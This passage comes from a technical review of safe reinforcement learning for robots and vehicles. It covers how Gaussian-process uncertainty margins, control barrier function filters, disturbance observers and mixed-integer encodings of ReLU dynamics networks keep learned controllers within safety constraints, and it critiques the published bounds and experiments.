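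The saving requires that the uncertainty about every column have the same shape up to a scale factor, and that the covariance of the measurement noise be proportional to A. In 30 repetitions on a simulated pendulum, the matrix-variate model was much faster than the general one and about as accurate. Versions of both models that ignored correlations between entries did worse.

Dhiman and colleagues choose their multiplier in a Bayesian way. They treat the true dynamics as a random draw from the GP, so the predicted dh/dt is normally distributed. For the barrier condition to hold with probability p at a single state and moment, the multiplier must be the p-quantile of the standard normal distribution, which is 1.64 for 95 per cent and 2.33 for 99 per cent.

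The multiplier is larger when the action affects h only through its second derivative, as when a motor sets a pendulum's angular acceleration but the safety limit is on its angle. The relevant quantity is then no longer normally distributed, so Dhiman and colleagues use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known mean and variance. The multiplier becomes √(p/(1 − p)), which is 4.36 when p is 95 per cent.

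They also subtract a fixed amount so that the condition stays true until the next control update. The length of time this margin covers depends on how quickly the dynamics can change. On a simulated car, their analytical bound on that rate was a few orders of magnitude above the numerical estimate, so a controller that used the bound would have to update far more often than necessary.

### The multiplier that a proof requires

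The Bayesian multiplier relies on the assumption that the real machine's residual resembles a draw from the prior. Castañeda and colleagues instead treat the residual as a fixed unknown function and use a theorem that bounds the error in predicting it at every state and action simultaneously. Such a bound is impossible for arbitrary functions, which could take any value between two measurements, so the theorem assumes that the residual belongs to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space and has norm at most B there.

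This space contains weighted sums of kernel functions centred at different points, Σ αᵢ k(xᵢ, ·), and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is Σ αᵢαⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). A bound on the norm limits both how large the residual can be and how fast it can change:

|Δ(x)| ≤ B √k(x, x)

|Δ(x) − Δ(x′)| ≤ B √(k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′)).

With the robot's kernel, the second bound is about 0.1B for places 10 centimetres apart. If the floor's effect changes by 0.5 metres per second over that distance, B must be at least 5, and if it changes by the same amount over 1 centimetre, B must be at least 50. A function with a sudden jump, as at the edge of a patch of ice, has no finite norm.

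The theorem also uses the maximum information gain κ, which measures how much N + 1 well-placed measurements could reduce the uncertainty about the function. It is the largest possible value of ½ ln det(I + σₙ⁻²K). With probability at least 1 − δ, the prediction is then within βσ of the truth for all states, permitted actions and amounts of data, where

β = √(2B² + 300 κ ln³((N + 1)/δ)).

The cruise controller used N = 189 data points and δ = 0.05, so log³((N + 1)/δ) = log³(3,800) ≈ 8.24³ ≈ 560. If κ = 1 and B is small, β ≈ √168,000 ≈ 410. But κ = 1 is a low estimate. With a prior standard deviation of 1 and noise of 0.1, a single measurement already has an information gain of 2.3, which raises β to about 620.

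A multiplier of 410 is close to useless. If B = 1 and the prior standard deviation is 1, the assumption alone implies that the residual never exceeds 1, yet the theorem's margin far from any data is 410. Even if the robot took all 189 measurements in one spot, with noise of 0.1, the standard deviation there would fall to 0.007 and the margin would still be 3.

Castañeda and colleagues report a confidence level of 0.95 but not the β used in their experiments. *Gaussian Process-based Min-norm Stabilizing Controller* does the same, and recommends finding B by trial and error. Capone and colleagues do not report β either. With β = 410, a standard deviation of only 0.01 metres per second would require a margin of 4.1, more than the nominal model's error of 2.9 in the cruise example. The learned controllers behaved much like controllers with the true equations, which suggests a far smaller multiplier,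 though very small standard deviations could also explain it. If the multiplier was about 2, the theorem does not cover the controllers used in the experiments.

Much of the 410 comes from the method of proof. Capone and colleagues use a later bound,

β = B + σₙ √(2(κ + 1 + ln(n/δ))),

where n is the number of learned outputs. For B = 1, σₙ = 1, N = 189, δ = 0.05 and one output, the rules compare as follows:

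| Rule | β for κ = 1 | β for κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Custom | 2 | 2 |
| Dhiman and colleagues, 95 per cent | 1.64 | 1.64 |
| Capone and colleagues | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Castañeda and colleagues | 410 | 1,300 |

For the squared exponential kernel, κ grows no faster than a power of ln N, so the multiplier in the later bound rises slowly as data arrive.

*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk et al., 2026) tightened the bound further by splitting the error into two parts. One comes from not having explored the function and is at most B times a standard deviation, and the other comes from measurement noise. Older bounds multiply the whole standard deviation by a factor that allows for noise, even far from the data, where the measurements have almost no weight in the prediction and so their noise hardly matters.

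One of their tests is a barrier condition in all but name. The system is

xₖ₊₁ = 0.5xₖ + uₖ − 1 + exp(−xₖ²) sin(10xₖ),

the last term is the unknown residual, and the controller must keep xₖ₊₁ ≥ 0.05xₖ. This is the discrete condition for h(x) = x and η = 0.95. Teutsch and colleagues counted the test states in which at least one action passed. Abbasi-Yadkori's bound from 2013, itself tighter than the one behind the figure of 410, left the fewest such states. With 1,000 data points, the new bound left the most.

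However, they set B = 1, which is too small for this residual. On each side of zero, its peaks and troughs have heights of about 0.98, 0.80, 0.54 and so on. They are so far apart relative to the kernel's length scale that their values are nearly uncorrelated under the kernel. The squared norm must therefore be at least the sum of the squared heights, about 4, so the norm is at least 2. The comparison of the bounds is still informative, but the theorem does not guarantee the 99.9 per cent confidence in the test.

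The bound B can be wrong even when the residual is a known formula, and it is much harder to get right for a real machine. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) calls the assumption of a known B "a severe limitation" and concludes that algorithms whose safety depends on such a bound cannot currently be shown to be safe in practice. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) still makes the assumption. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) gives a method for estimating the norm, but the method requires safe, noise-free access to the function. This is realistic for an existing controller that a faster program will imitate, but not for the unknown behaviour of a robot.

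Bayesian bounds that hold over the whole state space do not need B because they treat the residual as a draw from the GP. The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) explains that these bounds are appealing because the kernel's function space is typically smaller than the set of functions the GP can produce, and because norm-based bounds become less effective as the kernel gets smoother. The review nevertheless recommends non-Bayesian bounds where a controller needs robust safety guarantees. The designer must supply a believable prior for the Bayesian bounds or a believable B for the non-Bayesian ones.

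### What a wrong kernel does to the margin

The robot from the earlier example has one measurement, at 10 metres. If its program uses a length scale of 3 metres when 1 metre would be right, the standard deviation at 9 metres is 0.34 instead of 0.80, and with β = 2 the lower limit on Δ is −1.14. If the floor is steeper there and Δ is actually −1.5, the filter allows an approach at 0.61 metres per second when the true limit is 0.25. The correct length scale would have put the lower limit on Δ at −1.90, which is below the actual value.

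A length scale that is too short makes the margin too large. At 0.3 metres, the measurement barely reduces the uncertainty one metre away, so the margin there stays at its prior size. The robot is safe but needs data almost everywhere it goes. Setting s too small is dangerous in the same way as setting ℓ too long, because both make the standard deviation too small where data are scarce.

Fitting the kernel's length scales and signal variances to data helps only if the data show how the residual varies. Capone and colleagues fitted them to ten data points in their simulations, and ten points can easily miss a feature that lies between them. A larger norm bound B solves the problem only if the user knows how much larger it must be, because the same residual has a different norm under each kernel.

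The squared exponential kernel is flexible, but its function space contains no nonzero constant function on an interval or any other region with an interior. Capone and colleagues use this kernel in their cruise control example, where an error in the car's mass produces a constant error in the effect of the wheel force. The example therefore formally violates their assumption of a finite norm. The practical harm is probably slight, because functions in the space can come very close to a constant. Adding a constant to the kernel would fix this violation.

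The affine dot product kernel assumes that doubling an action doubles its effect. This is false for brakes that lock and motors that reach their maximum torque. A model fitted to gentle braking will then overestimate the effect of emergency braking, and its standard deviation will not account for this error.

### Computing cost

Fitting a GP requires factorizing the N × N matrix K + σₙ²I, which takes a number of operations proportional to N³. This is not a problem in the published simulations. On laptops, one control step of the cruise controller took 7.4 milliseconds on average with 189 data points. *Gaussian Process-based Min-norm Stabilizing Controller* reports 9.1 milliseconds with 425 points for the pendulum and 10.3 milliseconds with 961 points for a simulated vehicle.

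A reinforcement learning agent produces far more data. At 50 steps per second, ten minutes of driving gives 30,000 points. The matrix would fill about 7 gigabytes, and factorizing it would take roughly 9 trillion operations. *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Choi and colleagues, 2022) points out that adding one point to an existing factorization takes only about N² operations. N still grows, so the paper suggests discarding old data once the updates become too slow.

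Discarding old measurements without changing the kernel can raise the standard deviation but never lower it, so the margin grows and the filter becomes more cautious in places the robot has not visited recently. If the robot changes over time, for example because its brakes wear, discarding old measurements also removes data that no longer describe it.

Approximating the GP with a limited number of fixed functions is faster but riskier. A model with 100 such functions has only 100 unknown coefficients, and a few hundred measurements can be enough to estimate them all precisely. The standard deviation then becomes small everywhere, even where there is no data, although the real residual may not be a combination of those functions. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) adds a term to the margin to cover the largest error that the best such combination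 could make. The user must supply a bound on that error as well as the norm bound B.

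## Compensating controllers paired with model-free reinforcement learning

A GP margin determines which actions are allowed, but something else has to choose among them. Cheng and colleagues used ordinary reinforcement learning for that choice. Their algorithm, RL-CBF (CBF stands for control barrier function), pairs a model-free learning method with a filter that uses a dynamics model. The filter keeps the machine safe during training, but it also means the rewards often come from actions the policy did not propose.

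### The program at each step

In state x the policy proposes an action u_RL. A quadratic program then computes a correction a and a slack variable ε:

minimize ‖a‖² + Kε over a and ε ≥ 0, subject to

pᵀ[f(x) + g(x)(u_RL + a) + μ(x)] + q − β|p|ᵀσ(x) ≥ (1 − η)h(x) − ε

u_min ≤ u_RL + a ≤ u_max.

The machine executes u_RL + a. The barrier function is h(x) = pᵀx + q, so the left side of the first constraint is the predicted next value of h, corrected by the GP mean μ, minus the margin β|p|ᵀσ. Here σ lists the GP's standard deviation for each state variable, and |p| is p with every entry made positive. The last line keeps the executed action within the motors' limits. (Cheng and colleagues print ‖a‖ without the square, which gives the same correction when no slack is needed. They also leave ε ≥ 0 unstated, but without it the program could lower its objective by making ε negative, and it would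 always pick the most cautious action.)

Suppose the warehouse robot is 10 metres from the wall, with η = 0.25, a GP mean of −0.5, a standard deviation of 0.1 and β = 2. If the policy proposes 5 metres per second, the correction a must satisfy 8 − (5 + a) − 0.5 − 0.2 ≥ 6. The smallest correction that does so is a = −3.7, so the robot drives at 1.3 metres per second.

The slack variable lets the program return an action even when no action satisfies the barrier condition. With a margin of 0.5, a robot that cannot reverse had no permitted action at 3 metres. In that case, the program returns zero speed and ε = 0.25. The constant K penalizes slack and is very large, for example 10¹², so the program uses slack only when no action satisfies the condition without it. If the slack stays bounded on the enlarged set described earlier, the system stays in that set, though it may leave the original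 one.

The program runs at every time step. The policy and the GP change only between episodes, when the learning method updates the policy from the recorded rewards and the algorithm refits the GP to the recorded transitions. An unexpected transition during an episode therefore does not change the margin until the next episode.

### Compensating and guiding

Cheng and colleagues call the simplest arrangement a compensating controller. The policy proposes an action, the filter corrects it, and learning updates the policy around the proposed action. They consider this inefficient because the agent never executed that action. If a self-driving car's policy proposes an action that would hit an obstacle and the filter steers around it, the next update should start from the action that avoided the obstacle.

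Suppose an update lowers the warehouse robot's proposed speed at 10 metres from 5 metres per second to 4.8. The filter reduces both speeds to 1.3, so the robot behaves exactly as before and the reward doesn't indicate whether the change was an improvement.

The guiding version adds all past corrections to the proposal before filtering it again. In episode k the machine executes

u_k(x) = u_RL,k(x) + [a₀(x) + … + a_(k−1)(x)] + a_k(x),

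where a_j is the correction from episode j. If the first episode's correction was −3.7, a policy output of 5 now gives a proposal of 1.3 and an output of 4.8 gives 1.1. Both pass, the robot drives at different speeds, and learning can find out which earns more.

Computing the bracket exactly takes a lot of memory and computation because each past correction depends on the policy of its own episode. After 100 episodes, the program would have to store about 100 old networks and, at every step, solve about 100 quadratic programs in sequence. Cheng and colleagues replace the bracket with a second neural network, so the controller needs only two networks and one quadratic program. After each episode, they train the second network to match its own previous output plus the newest correction at the states the machine visited in that episode. Its output can therefore drift at other states.

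### Which guarantees survive

The safety guarantee still holds under this approximation because the final quadratic program constrains the action the machine will execute, however that action was proposed. If the program needs no slack anywhere in the safe set and the GP's confidence interval holds, the set is forward invariant. Cheng and colleagues apply the interval's probability, 1 − δ, to this whole statement, which is open to objections discussed later.

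Their second guarantee concerns reward. It holds for trust region policy optimization (TRPO), a learning method that limits how far each update may move the policy:

J(proposal in episode k) ≥ J(executed controller in episode k − 1) − 2λγδ_π/(1 − γ)².

J is the expected discounted reward, and γ here is the discount factor. δ_π limits the size of the update, and λ is the largest average gain or loss in any state from following the new proposal for one step instead of the old controller. With γ = 0.99, the subtracted term is 19,800 λδ_π, so the bound excludes only very large losses.

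Another problem is that the bound applies to the "proposal", which is the policy output plus the past corrections. The machine never runs this controller, because it also adds the newest correction. Cheng and colleagues reply that the newest correction soon shrinks to zero, after which the two controllers are the same.

A more serious problem lies in the proof, which shifts the old and new policies by the same past corrections. A common shift leaves the distance between two probability distributions unchanged, but the second network only approximates those corrections, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may then fail. Their practical algorithm uses the second network, so the bound does not cover it. The proof seems to have a gap even without the network. It treats the correction as depending on the state alone, but TRPO samples its actions at random and the filter computes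 each correction from the sampled action. For example, a proposal of 5 gets a correction of −3.7, while a proposal of 4 gets −2.7.

### A pendulum and a line of cars

Cheng and colleagues tested TRPO and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) on two simulated tasks, each with and without the barrier. DDPG trains a second network, the critic, to predict the future reward of any action, and adjusts the policy toward actions with higher predicted reward.

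In the first task, a motor had to balance a pendulum upright and keep it within 1 radian of vertical. The nominal model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40 per cent each. With the barrier, both methods stayed in the safe region throughout training and quickly came close to the best possible reward. Without it, both violated the limit severely while learning, and they found an equally good controller more slowly and only some of the time. The filter held the pendulum near the edge of the safe region under the first policy. Under the last policy, the pendulum went straight upright and the correction was zero, which supports the claim that corrections fade.

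In the second task, five cars drove in a line and the algorithm controlled the fourth. The reward favored low fuel use, and the barrier enforced a minimum gap of 2 metres to the cars in front and behind. The nominal model left out drag and was inaccurate about how strongly the other drivers reacted, and every car's acceleration had random noise. The versions with the barrier had no violations, while almost all trials without it had collisions, even late in training. TRPO learned faster and reached a higher reward with the barrier than without. DDPG failed to find a good policy either way but still had no violations with the barrier, which is evidence that the filter's protection does not depend on successful learning.

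Both tasks are easier than they look. Torque on the real pendulum is 2.7 times as effective as the nominal model predicts, and holding the pendulum at a given angle takes about half the predicted torque. The filter therefore tends to push harder than necessary when it has to stop an outward swing. The heavy cruise-control car had the opposite error, with brakes weaker than the model predicted. A pendulum longer and heavier than its model would have been a harder test.

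The car task permits accelerations from −100 to 100. In metres per second squared, that is about ten times gravity, far more than any real car's brakes can produce, so the action limits can rarely have forced the program to use slack.

Because the reward depends on the angle, keeping the pendulum near vertical also accomplishes part of the task. Some of the faster learning may come from this overlap. The experiments do not compare the compensating version with the guiding one, so they cannot show how much the past corrections helped.

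### Four restrictions in the design

Restricting h to affine functions makes the safe set a convex region with flat sides. Such a set can describe a room or a lane but not the space on all sides of a pillar, so another program would have to choose in advance which side to pass.

The residual d(x) is assumed not to depend on the action. The pendulum experiment breaks this assumption because a wrong mass changes the effect of the torque, so the measured residual at a given angle varies with the torque. A GP that takes only the state as input can at best learn the average residual over recent torques, and that average goes out of date when the policy changes. The pendulum stayed safe anyway, perhaps because the error mostly had the harmless sign. The drag in the car task fits the assumption because it depends on speed, which is part of the state.

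Cheng and colleagues fit the GP to only the latest batch of about 1,000 points to limit computing time. Once the policy balances well, those points all come from near the upright position, so the GP reverts to its prior near the edge of the safe region. If the prior is wide enough, the filter just becomes conservative there again. But if the program also refits the kernel to the latest points, their residuals may all be small, which would narrow the prior. If a gust then knocked the pendulum towards the edge, the filter would lack both the old correction and an adequate margin.

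Cheng and colleagues also assume that h is valid, which they call a significant assumption. The pendulum's safe region limits only the angle, so it includes states from which the motor cannot stop an outward swing in time. The warehouse robot's set x ≥ 2 has the same flaw.

### Learning the residual by reinforcement

A residual that depends on the action was the target of Choi, Castañeda and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*. Their simulated robot has two legs and must place each foot on a stepping stone at a random distance. All its parts have twice the mass and inertia of the nominal model. Two barrier functions confine the swinging foot, and the motors affect only their second time derivative, which has the form

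nominal prediction + Δ₁(x) + Δ₂(x)u.

A neural network with 25 outputs estimates Δ₁, Δ₂, and the corresponding terms for the friction limit, the requirement that the foot press down on the ground, and a stability constraint. A quadratic program adds these estimates to the nominal constraints and computes the motor commands.

The reinforcement learning policy outputs a correction to the model. Its reward is minus the squared difference between the predicted and measured derivatives, with a penalty for failures such as falling. After 133 training episodes of ten steps each, the robot crossed 20 random stones without missing one or slipping. Over ten runs, the same program without the learned terms missed a stone after an average of 5.6 steps.

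Choi and colleagues subtract no margin. The program uses the network's estimate as if it were exact, so nothing protects the robot while that estimate is still poor. They also tested the trained controller on a robot of normal weight carrying a load on its torso. The robot stayed within the limits for loads of 43 to 72 kilograms, or 134 to 225 per cent of its own mass. The lower end suggests that a correction learned for a heavy robot can be too strong for a lightly loaded one.

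Learning also requires a nominal controller that works long enough to collect data. When the real masses were 0.7 times their nominal values, the nominal controller failed after one step, but training still succeeded. At 0.5 times the nominal values, the controller failed after 0.06 seconds and training failed too.

This problem may not need reinforcement learning, because every step supplies a measured value that ordinary regression could fit. Choi and colleagues answer that their method improves the program gradually while exploring the relevant states, but they leave open which approach is better. One risk of using reinforcement learning here is that the network's output influences where the robot goes, so training could in principle raise the reward by steering the robot towards states where prediction is easy.

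### Putting the filter inside the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Emam, Notomista and colleagues, 2021) keeps the GP from RL-CBF and changes the rest. It switches to the continuous-time condition, which is linear in the action for any smooth h, so round obstacles are no longer a problem. For each state variable, the GP gives an interval of μ ± kσ for the disturbance. These intervals form a box, and the filter requires the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance in it.

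The worst disturbance always lies at a corner of the box. Emam and colleagues list all the corners, and there are 4,096 of them for a drone with twelve state variables, but a formula gives the same answer directly. The margin is k times the sum of |∂h/∂xᵢ|σᵢ, which is Cheng and colleagues' margin with the gradient of h in place of p. The new filter covers more shapes of safe set, but it treats model error in the same way, and its disturbance still depends only on the state.

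Emam and colleagues make a larger change to the learning method by dropping the second network and treating the filter as the last layer of the policy. The critic evaluates the executed action, and the training program differentiates through the quadratic program to compute how that action would change with the proposed action. They also use the GP to generate short simulated drives as extra training data.

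Emam and colleagues compared their method with two baselines, a plain filter and a filter with Cheng and colleagues' second network, using ten random seeds per method. On a wheeled robot among round obstacles, every method found a good policy, and differentiating through the filter helped only slightly. It helped a great deal on a version of the five-car task. There, several runs with the plain filter failed to learn a meaningful policy, which Emam and colleagues attribute to the filter braking and accelerating abruptly in ways the learning method could not anticipate. The five-car results are evidence for accounting for the filter's corrections, which the original experiments did not provide.

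No run violated a constraint. But in the car task, acceleration affects the gap only through the gap's second derivative, and Emam and colleagues give no proof for their extension to that case. The hidden error also affected only the other four cars, so the controlled car's response to its pedals matched the model exactly.

A policy trained with a filter can learn the training obstacles along with the task. Emam and colleagues found that the learned values were low around those obstacles, which misleads the robot when the obstacles move. Their remedy is to ignore future corrections when estimating future reward, while still filtering every executed action. They tested this on 200 new layouts for each of two robots:

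| Training method | Wheeled robot reached goal (%) | Drone reached goal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No obstacles and no filter | 81 | 87 |
| Plain filter | 21 | 34 |
| Filter inside the policy | 17 | 52 |
| Filter inside the policy, future corrections ignored | 63 | 69 |

On the wheeled robot, the filter inside the policy transferred no better than the plain one. The method that learned best with the training obstacles was therefore not the best choice for a robot whose obstacles will change.

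### Replacing the learned model with an observer

GP filters are conservative until they have data. *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2022) avoids this wait by using a disturbance observer, a small program that continuously infers the current disturbance from the difference between predicted and measured motion. In simulations of a wheeled robot and a two-dimensional model of a drone, the paper reports fewer violations and faster learning than a method that combined barrier functions with a GP.

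The margin then depends on how quickly the disturbance changes. In *Safe Learning-Based Adaptive Augmentation Control for Fixed-Wing UAV under Uncertainty*, Raguse, Kracke and colleagues (2026) prove that the estimation error settles below the disturbance's maximum rate of change divided by the observer's gain. If the floor's effect on the warehouse robot changes by at most 0.2 metres per second each second and the gain is 10 per second, the error settles below 0.02 metres per second. An observer is not trained, so it cannot forget earlier training, but it also cannot predict the disturbance at a place the robot has not reached. The bound also fails if the disturbance jumps, which can happen when the disturbance depends on the action and an exploring policy changes the action abruptly.

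Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2024), in *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning*, combined the two approaches by learning a residual model and using an observer to estimate the remaining disturbance. They report that the combination worked better than either approach alone on simulated navigation tasks, and they also tried it on a small physical racing car.

### How corrections distort policy updates

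In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of the flat-response problem seen with the compensating controller. They call it action aliasing, in which a filter that returns the nearest safe action maps many unsafe proposals to the same one. They compared two ways of training with such a filter. One treats the filter as part of the environment, as in the compensating controller, and the other makes it part of the policy, as Emam and colleagues did.

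If the filter is treated as part of the environment, the critic estimates the value of the action the policy proposes, before filtering. The filter reduces proposals of 5, 4.8 and 1.5 metres per second to 1.3, so a perfect critic gives them all the same value. The critic's gradient with respect to the proposed speed is then zero over this range, and a method such as DDPG, which follows that gradient, gets no information about how to improve the policy.

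If the filter belongs to the policy, the same loss of information appears in the filter's derivative. For a constraint bu + c ≥ 0, the formula for the corrected action gives the derivative

I − bᵀb/‖b‖²

wherever the filter intervenes. This matrix removes any change in the proposal along b. If the robot chooses speed and steering and only speed affects h, learning can still improve the steering but gets no signal about speed.

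The best achievable reward is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the environment or placed inside the policy. For methods that sample actions at random and learn only the value of states, Markgraf and colleagues prove that even the individual updates are identical. The approaches differ for deterministic policies because the filter's derivative along b is always zero, whereas a learned critic is never perfectly flat, and its errors can leave a slope that the policy can learn from. In tests with TD3, a successor of DDPG, treating the filter as part of the environment usually worked better, and several runs with the filter inside the policy did not converge.

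A common remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward, proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. A proposal of 5 then scores worse than 1.5, so the policy again has a direction in which to improve. For filters inside the policy, Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that predicts future penalties. The policy's training objective can include either this critic or a simpler distance penalty. On all four tasks, the better of these two options matched or beat the version that treats the filter as part of the environment and has its own penalty, but it took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Results depend on the penalty's weight, and the main comparison uses the best of four weights for each method. With randomly sampled actions, every remedy slightly lowered the reward on a navigation task where the best route passes close to obstacles.

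These experiments use safe sets computed in advance, so the filter never changes. A GP filter changes after every episode, which affects whether the critic should rate the proposed or the executed action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends the executed action, because the critic otherwise credits outcomes to actions that were never applied. With a fixed filter, rating proposals is also consistent, since each proposal always leads to the same executed action. After a GP update, the same proposal may lead to a different action, so old records of proposals become misleading. Records of executed actions remain correct as long as the machine itself does not change. A filter inside the policy also takes b from the model, so if the model is wrong about which actions affect h, the derivative will remove the wrong direction.

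Researchers disagree about whether the policy needs to take the filter into account. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves convergence for policies whose training ignores the filter, provided the same filter stays in place afterwards. The proof treats the filter as part of the environment, so ordinary convergence results apply. In simulated navigation tasks, filtered training had no violations and matched or exceeded the final reward of unfiltered training. On this view, guiding corrections and penalties can speed up learning but cannot raise the final reward.

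But the theorem requires a fixed filter that never blocks a safe action, and a GP-tightened filter meets neither requirement. The result also depends on the learning method reaching the optimum, which a flat critic can prevent.

A filter can also leave a system stuck if the controller was designed without accounting for it. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) show that adding a filter to a stable controller can create new resting points and endless loops. For example, a robot driving straight toward a goal behind a pillar may stop in front of the pillar. For linear systems, they tune the controller and the filter together, which removes such resting points while keeping the safe set invariant.

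Raguse and colleagues instead hide the corrections from the learning method. Their simulated aircraft has a conventional controller, and reinforcement learning adjusts estimates of the aerodynamic errors so that the aircraft follows a reference model. When the filter overrides a command, the aircraft departs from the reference, and the learning method would treat this as an aerodynamic error and counteract the correction. Raguse and colleagues therefore apply the filter's correction to the reference model as well, which removes the difference. Without this step, the estimates grew during the test flight until they reached their limits. The method works because the reward measures the distance from a reference, so it would not carry over to a reward for saving fuel, which has no reference to adjust.

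*HULK* (2026) uses the filter only during training. In simulation, its humanoid robot executes the filtered actions, but the policy is updated on the actions it originally proposed. An extra reward encourages the policy to propose actions that need little correction. *HULK* acknowledges that the policy, which is deployed without the filter, does not inherit the invariance guarantee, so its safety depends on how well it learned to avoid needing correction.

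## Mixed-integer programming with ReLU network dynamics

The filters described so far are fast because the action enters the barrier condition in a simple way, either linearly or through the length of a vector. A neural network that takes the state and action together as input lacks this structure. Wei and Liu showed that a controller can still find the best permitted action exactly by rewriting the network as a mixed-integer program (MIP), an optimization problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1. The solution is exact only for the network, and the real machine may behave differently.

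### Why the quadratic program fails

The networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs to get the pre-activation v, then outputs z = max(0, v). A network of such units is piecewise linear, meaning that its inputs fall into regions within which the predicted next state changes linearly with the action.

Suppose a pillar stands straight ahead of the warehouse robot. The action u is a steering command between −1 and 1, and the network predicts that the next value of h will be

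0.5 max(0, u) + 0.5 max(0, −u) − 0.2.

This equals 0.5|u| − 0.2. With η = 1, the next h must be at least zero, so the robot may steer only at u ≤ −0.4 or u ≥ 0.4. These two separate intervals form a non-convex set, and an action halfway between two permitted ones can hit the pillar. If the policy proposes −0.1, the nearest permitted action is −0.4, but a solver that starts at 1 and moves gradually towards the proposal will stop at 0.4.

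Wei and Liu point out another difficulty with general nonlinear solvers. Many use second derivatives to decide where to search next, but the second derivatives of a piecewise linear function carry no useful information.

A simpler approach is to try many random actions and keep the best one that satisfies the condition for the network. But random sampling cannot prove that no action satisfies the condition, and it finds the nearest permitted action only approximately.

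### Encoding the network exactly

Wei and Liu's method, MIND-SIS, has one part that runs beforehand and another that runs at every control step. The latter treats the output of every hidden unit as a variable in the optimization problem, along with the action and the next state. The weighted sums are already linear constraints, so only the ReLU operation, z = max(0, v), needs special treatment.

The program first computes a lower bound v_min and an upper bound v_max for each pre-activation by interval arithmetic. If one number lies between 1 and 2 and another between 3 and 4, for example, their difference lies between −3 and −1. The program applies this reasoning layer by layer. A unit with v_max ≤ 0 always outputs zero, and a unit with v_min ≥ 0 always outputs v, so neither needs a 0/1 variable. Every undecided unit gets a switch s that is either 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

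z ≥ v

z ≥ 0

z ≤ v − v_min(1 − s)

z ≤ v_max s.

When s = 1, the first and third inequalities force z = v, and the other two ensure that v ≥ 0. When s = 0, the second and fourth force z = 0, and the other two ensure that v ≤ 0.

In a small example, a network has one hidden unit with pre-activation 2u − 1 and output z, where the action u lies between −1 and 1. The predicted next state is 0.9 + 0.5z and must not exceed 1. The pre-activation ranges from −3 to 1, so the unit can be active or inactive, and the last two inequalities become z ≤ 2u + 2 − 3s and z ≤ s. When the switch s is 0, z is 0 and the program permits every u up to 0.5. When s is 1, z = 2u − 1, and the state limit requires z ≤ 0.2, so u can range from 0.5 to 0.6. The two cases together permit u ≤ 0.6, so a filter would reduce a proposed action of 0.8 to 0.6.

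A hundred undecided units have 2¹⁰⁰ possible switch settings, about 10³⁰. In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with the number of units, but modern solvers can usually rule out large groups of settings at once. The four inequalities are exact for any valid v_min and v_max, but looser bounds leave more units undecided and give the solver more settings to search.

The encoding is exact for the network but not for the safety index φ, which is generally a nonlinear function of the next state. Wei and Liu approximate the change in φ by its slope at the current state times the predicted change in state. They prove that the resulting error is at most twice the largest change in φ that the network's dynamics allow in one step. To offset an error of that size from states where φ is well above zero, the controller would have to make φ fall faster than it can. Their lemma about returning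 to safety from such states is therefore true only because no action meets its condition.

The controller also needs a permitted action at every state it reaches, so the second part of MIND-SIS tunes φ in advance. For an obstacle at distance d, the index is φ = d_min^α₁ − d^α₁ − α₂ḋ + β, where d_min is the smallest safe distance and ḋ is the rate at which d changes. An evolutionary search adjusts α₁, α₂ and β until every sampled state has a permitted action. A lemma extends this result to the states between the samples. It assumes that every state lies within a distance r of a sample, and that every sample has an action that satisfies the condition by a margin of k_φ(1 + k_f Δt)r, where k_φ and k_f limit how fast φ and the network's output can change. The reported tests do not establish the second assumption, because they count a state as feasible without this margin. The required margin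 is also sizable. It must exceed 1.2, because with 100 combinations of heading and speed per location, some states are at least 0.3 from the nearest sample, and the learned φ changes by up to 4.1 per unit of speed. A denser grid would reduce the margin, but the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### Tracking and safety experiments

Wei and Liu trained networks to model the dynamics of a simulated vehicle. The state is the vehicle's position in the plane, speed and heading, and the actions are acceleration and turning rate. The controller follows a reference path by choosing the action that brings the predicted next state as close as possible to the next point on the path, rather than by filtering actions proposed by a policy.

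Their first test had no safety constraint and used 500 randomly generated waypoints per network. They produced the waypoints by running the same network with random actions, so an action with zero error always existed. The tracking error therefore measures the optimality gap, the distance between the solver's answer and the best possible one. The baselines were random sampling and Ipopt, a widely used nonlinear solver. For the network with 100 ReLUs, the results were:

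| Method | Mean tracking error | Time per step (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program | Below 10⁻⁸ | 0.36 |
| 1,000 random samples | 0.129 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 random samples | 0.041 | 0.21 |
| 100,000 random samples | 0.012 | 2.08 |
| Ipopt | 1.871 | 0.03 |

Ipopt was fast because it quickly got stuck at poor solutions. Taking ten times as many random samples reduced the error by a factor of about three, as expected with two action variables. At that rate, sampling would need more than a trillion times as many samples to match the mixed-integer program, and the error would fall even more slowly for a robot with more motors.

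Solving took 0.8 seconds for a network with 200 ReLUs in two hidden layers, and 1.2 seconds for one with 150 ReLUs in three. Depth can therefore affect solve time more than the number of units does, likely in part because interval bounds loosen from layer to layer and leave more units that could be either active or inactive.

The second test added safety constraints. In 100 tasks the vehicle had to avoid an obstacle, and in another 100 it had to stay within a range of distances from a moving target.

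| Safety index | Avoidance: violations (%) | Avoidance: no permitted action (%) | Following: violations (%) | Following: no permitted action (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance only | 100 | 100 | 56 | 57 |
| Tuned by hand | 0 | 11 | 0 | 18 |
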